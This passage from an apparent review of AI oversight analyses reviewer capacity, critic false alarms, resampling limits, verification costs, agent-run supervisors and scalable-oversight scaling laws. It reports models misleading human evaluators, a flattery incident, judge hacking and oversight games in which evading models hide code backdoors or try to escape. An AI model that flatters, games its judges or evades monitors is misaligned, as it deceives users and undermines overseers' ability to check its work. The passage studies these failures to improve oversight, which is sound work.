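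The human results still stand, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The critique removes most of the evidence that ordinary training causes this. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that models trained on approval can mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a well-known case of a model flattering its users, in which GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

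### Making people check

A process can require human approval at every stage without getting any real checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a tool for writing literature reviews that stops at several points until a researcher confirms the result. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The survey measured attitudes after a short trial, so it doesn't show how many people would skip the checks.

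Cognitive forcing is a stronger remedy. It makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Islam and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked it less than easier designs. It is only a partial solution, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer before they saw CORA's and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Explanations are easier to add, but Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias.

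A critic model can help with the search itself, though in the tests of CriticGPT people contributed mainly by removing its false claims.

Another approach is to hold people responsible for understanding what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin's group proposes applying this to AI laboratories through comprehension audits. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or software and call the people responsible for it to a meeting at short notice, where they would have to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. If they failed, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they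 had filled the gap in their understanding.

The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 25% of audits would find a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A small sample can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it is likely to miss the one neglected project that matters. No laboratory has tried these audits, so the main uncertainty is whether they would work at all. Staff might learn to prepare for the meeting instead of reading the code when they approve it.

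Even a successful audit would show only that someone understands the work, and people can understand a design and still overlook a bug in it. An operator could measure how much its reviewers catch by occasionally planting a harmless fault in their normal work and counting how many of them report it, with a safeguard to remove any fault they miss. This would avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's experiment, because the reviewers would be checking code they care about.

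## Cost and capacity as the volume of output grows

Reviewers who read carefully can still fall behind. If a loop produces *N* outputs a day and escalates a share *e* of them to people, who need *m* minutes for each, the reviewers keep up only while

$$N \times e \times m \le \text{reviewer minutes per day}$$

If a system produces 100,000 outputs a day and 20% are escalated for a three-minute human review, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, which requires 125 people working eight hours each. If output grows by 10% and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 2,000 outputs a day. If output grows tenfold, the same staff can keep up only by reviewing 2% of outputs instead of 20%, or by spending 18 seconds on each review instead of three minutes.

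Cheaper generation helps little when checking is the main cost. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on making discoveries with AI, points out that the speed of checking then limits the rate of discovery. If producing a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $20, a budget of $2,100 covers 100 checked candidates, and free generation would raise that to only 105.

At Meta, code changes became both longer and more frequent, so each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier. If review time is proportional to length, reviewers who kept up before can now read only about a third of the code. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR, Meta's automated review system, has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them (62%) into the codebase. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 changes a day, the other 38% would still leave about 9,500 for people to review. If each took ten minutes, that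 would be full-time work for about 200 reviewers.

Meta increased the share of changes that RADAR approves by letting the safest 50% past the risk score instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues found no sign that this reduced safety, but their incident and revert figures cover the whole rollout and don't separate the periods before and after the increase. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over three or four times as long.

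One part of RADAR avoids the capacity limit. When a fixed program makes the same edit in thousands of places, engineers review the program once, and its changes need no individual AI review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends more generally that people decide on designs and rules, which are few, and leave the many individual changes to mechanical checks. This works only if the rule determines what each change does, so Meta still checks every change when a language model writes the edits.

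More capacity doesn't guarantee more checking either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the ability to oversee work from actual oversight, because an organisation may skip checks to save time or money.

### More false alarms as generators improve

When a generator makes fewer errors, a larger share of a critic's alarms are false. Suppose a critic catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. The table shows the results for 100,000 outputs if people spend three minutes on each alarm.

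| Share of outputs that are wrong | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review hours | Review minutes per real error | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 675 | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 293 | 19.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 254 | 170 | 10 |

The operator still benefits from the better generator, because far fewer errors get through. But a hundredfold drop in errors cuts review hours by only 62%, since nearly all the remaining alarms are false. Keeping precision at 67% when 1% of outputs are wrong would require lowering the critic's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%. Human reviewers also tend to miss more when errors are rare, so the last row probably overstates how well the loop performs.

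The table assumes that the critic catches 90% of errors whichever model makes them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that software tests tend to miss a larger share of errors when the model is stronger. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the usual tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by accuracy almost matched the ranking by how often wrong programs passed.

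Adjusting the threshold can fix part of this problem for critics that return a score. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model, using 19 reward models as critics. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After he reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did, about the number expected by chance.

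### The ceiling on resampling

A loop can save human time by sending rejected answers back to the generator until the critic accepts one. But the critic's errors limit how reliable the accepted answers can be, however many attempts the loop makes. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the critic accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted answers are right. More attempts raise the chance that the critic accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

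Iyengar gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that one attempt is right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a right answer after up to *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

In the example, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.26. The table also shows stricter critics that still accept 90% of right answers.

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
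|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 31.3% | 48.5% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 1% | 18.0% | 32.6% | 54.1% | 83.8% | 95.7% |
| 0% | 18.0% | 32.8% | 54.8% | 86.3% | 100% |

The three critics look almost the same with one or two attempts, so a small trial can miss a flaw that will matter with more attempts.

Real workloads mix easy and hard questions, and accepted answers have a lower accuracy ceiling on the hard ones. With the same critic, accepted answers are right 97% of the time on a question that the generator answers correctly in 80% of attempts, but only 16% of the time on one that it answers correctly in 2% of attempts. Answers to easy questions pass early, so extra attempts go mainly to the hard questions, and an operator should put less trust in an answer that passes after many attempts.

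Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used short Python problems to show that repeated attempts can improve results only so far. They generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. The researchers then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the standard tests. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

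Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more "false positives", by which they mean the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar found that stronger models produce more, but counted the share of wrong programs that pass. Both findings can be right. Suppose every correct program passes the tests. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model is still safer to use, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

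Adding judges raises the maximum success rate only if the judges tend to reject wrong answers. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict from a set of eight language-model judges with a majority vote of nine. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the extra verdicts changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA's science questions, the extra verdicts raised it by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. Kohli's limit on effective votes explains part of the difference, but the direction of the shared mistakes also matters, because if judges tend to accept a particular wrong answer, a majority vote makes its acceptance almost certain.

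Filtering can do harm if there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the tasks in one attempt. Submitting only the patches that a model judge scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. If rejected patches went to human reviewers instead, the correct ones wouldn't be lost, but each would take up reviewers' time.

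### Spending computation on checks or on more answers

An operator with a fixed computing budget can check each answer more thoroughly or generate more answers and take the most common one. Comparisons that ignore the cost of checking make it look better than it is. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, calculated the cost of *S* solutions with *V* checks each as

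$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main experiment, a check was up to twice as long as a solution and each solution got 32 checks. One checked solution therefore cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

The table shows the extra computation that checking needed, compared with a majority vote, to match the vote's best result and to beat it.

| Model and task | To match the vote | To beat it | Improvement |
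|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double |

For most budgets, generating more solutions was a better use of computation than checking them. Checking helped more on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority and so loses a vote. A model trained to check needed as little as one sixteenth of the computation an untrained one needed to reach the same result. When Singhi and colleagues varied both the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, they found that the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the computation budget. With 100 times the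 budget, that means about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many checks of each.

These exponents don't seem to carry over to other settings. Iyengar used them as a fixed rule, which worked almost perfectly for one mathematics dataset with model judges. In another mathematics test, the rule lost about 12 percentage points because it selected a model too large for small budgets. He proposes instead measuring the generator and critic on a small labelled sample and calculating the best split. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

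Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has model judges examine every step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to. On GPQA, the certified answers were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for all first answers, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. It wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, enough for eight ordinary answers. Generating eight ordinary answers instead, and accepting only the problems on which they agreed most, gave 82.9% accuracy at the same coverage. The 4.8-point difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5.

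Many of the system's refusals came from formatting failures rather than doubtful answers. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because a model failed to write the steps in a valid form. An operator who treated every refusal as a warning would send many sound answers for human review. The certified reasoning was also less reliable than the certified answers. An outside model checked all the accepted chains and rejected about a third, although its rejections don't prove that the reasoning was wrong.

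How a check uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it uses. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares up to 64 repeated verdicts on a solution with a procedure that proposes specific errors and then tests each one. The procedure did at least as well at every budget shown. *BudgetVerify* (2026) chooses between no check, a light check and a full new solution for each financial question. The gains were large at first but shrank as the checks used more computation. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that checking answers about videos was worthwhile only when the checker was clearly stronger than the generator and came from another model family, and when voting still left room for improvement. If reading the generator's answers doesn't help the stronger model, it should answer the question itself.

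Most of these comparisons use questions with short answers that a program can count. Nobody can take a majority vote over 30 different reports or software redesigns, so voting, which takes fewer resources than checking, often can't replace it for the work that takes reviewers longest.

### Interruptions in long agent runs

An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and even a rare alarm per action then becomes a frequent alarm per task. If a score escalates a share *e* of steps, independently of one another, the chance that a run of *n* steps has at least one interruption is

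$$1-(1-e)^n$$

| Steps in the run | 1% of steps escalated | 0.1% escalated | 0.01% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

If the score flags 1% of steps, half of all long runs stop within the first 69 steps, so an agent left to work overnight will probably spend much of the night waiting for a reviewer. To interrupt no more than a tenth of 200-step runs, the score could flag at most about one step in 1,900. The problem is less severe in practice because alarms tend to cluster. If they always came in blocks of ten consecutive steps, the same 1% rate would affect about 18% of 200-step runs, and a reviewer could deal with each block at once.

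The reliability of single steps is a poor predictor of the reliability of a whole run. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only 13% of runs are free of errors. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, the figure could be as high as 99%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that good calibration at each step doesn't give a good estimate for the run, because each step depends on the agent's earlier outputs and errors are therefore correlated. A confidence score at the end comes too late to prevent damage, so an operator needs an estimate that the system updates as the run proceeds.

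There is no settled way to combine the probabilities for individual steps into an estimate for a whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods that multiply the step probabilities and methods that take the lowest one. For 200 steps at 99% each, multiplying gives 13% and taking the lowest gives 99%. An operator would have to compare such estimates with the results of complete runs, which take longer to collect and grade than single answers.

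Another model can take a person's place in monitoring an agent's run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests supervisor models that examine an agent's work at checkpoints and may intervene. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved results by a net 29.1 and 27.5 points. They also wrote the most reasoning, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per checkpoint. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000 and did worse. At 5,900 tokens per checkpoint, checking every step of a 200-step run would take nearly 1.2 million tokens, so the choice of checkpoints matters.

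False alarms did little harm in this test. When a supervisor stepped in unnecessarily, it mostly issued a refund or sent an email shortly before the agent would have, and the agent then finished the task. An unnecessary intervention in a half-finished database migration could be much worse. The supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of the successful runs by the test's Qwen agent (16 alarms) and 8% of those by weaker agents (5 alarms). These counts are too small to show that stronger agents generally cause more false alarms.

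### Overseeing more capable models

These calculations take the critic's accuracy as given, but it may fall as generators become more capable than their critics. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast. They had models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

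$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{evader}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. The researchers then compared the ratings in each game with a model's general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on model answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly. The table gives their estimates for overseeing a model 400 points above the overseer in general capability.

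| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% | Both improve, overseers faster |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Both improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseers improve, the escaping AI doesn't |

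Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would win 50% of the time. None of the four results would be acceptable for a real safety check.

The estimates already include a possible remedy called nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the most capable model is 800 points above the first overseer, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general capability. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage between equal models, one direct step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps raise this to 25%, and four steps to 33%, the best possible result. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 1% of the time and extra steps lower the success rate, so nesting can help only when overseers already have an advantage.

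The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the researchers told the evading models to deceive and the tasks were simple. In the coding game, smarter attackers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. The nested calculation also assumes that each successful step produces a trustworthy overseer for the next and that the steps fail independently, but models that share training data may well fail in the same ways.

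The gap in capability between judge and generator may not be the right thing to measure either. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to earn a judge's approval on school mathematics, using 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly rose. In one preplanned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its generator was fooled 3.5 times sooner. That judge was also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and better judges were generally harder to fool, so a judge's own quality may matter more than its lead. However, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations with so few combinations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than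 their generators.

Changing the kind of check may work better than using a larger judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system where a language model extracts individual facts from an agent's work and a logic program decides whether they satisfy the rules. The experiment paired judges and agents of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents got larger, and asking them to reason first didn't reliably help. The formal system's advantage over these judges grew with the size of the agent, and it worked well even when the smallest model extracted the facts. But the logic program relies on those facts, so a false one can still lead to a wrong verdict.

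### What a formal checker changes

A formal checker for mathematics almost completely removes the capacity limit. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already checked, so no one has to review the individual steps of an accepted proof. Stroebl and colleagues treat such checkers as the exception to the resampling ceiling because no wrong proof passes. The only limit in this case, shown in the last row of the resampling table, is how many attempts the operator can afford.

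Checking proofs by machine can save a great deal of reading. Suppose a model writes a million-line proof in Lean. A person reading one line a minute would need nearly nine years of full-time work to get through it, whereas Lean checks every line automatically.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of one half, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Before anyone relies on a Lean proof of it, someone has to confirm that the Lean definition of the function is the usual one, that the statement excludes only the trivial zeros, and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. If the statement accidentally excluded other zeros too, Lean would accept a correct proof of a weaker claim. For a famous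 conjecture, many experts can check the statement, which is short and doesn't get longer as the proof does.

This advantage shrinks when every output needs its own formal statement. If a model writes 100,000 proofs a day, each of a different claim, and a person spends three minutes comparing each statement with the original problem, the comparisons take 5,000 hours a day. That is five times the load in the first example, because people now have to look at every output. Gupta and colleagues point out that even a modest formal test of their system would need this comparison. A model could make the comparison instead, but its mistakes would bring back the false alarms and missed errors that the formal checker removed.

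Software can be checked automatically only in part. Programs can run tests quickly, but the HumanEval results show how many wrong programs can pass. A proof that covers every case needs an exact description of what the program should do, and for most software nobody has written one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifying legal work requires a qualified practitioner's judgment. An operator who produces ten times as many legal opinions will therefore need ten times as much of the practitioners' time, unless the practitioners read a smaller share or spend less time on each.
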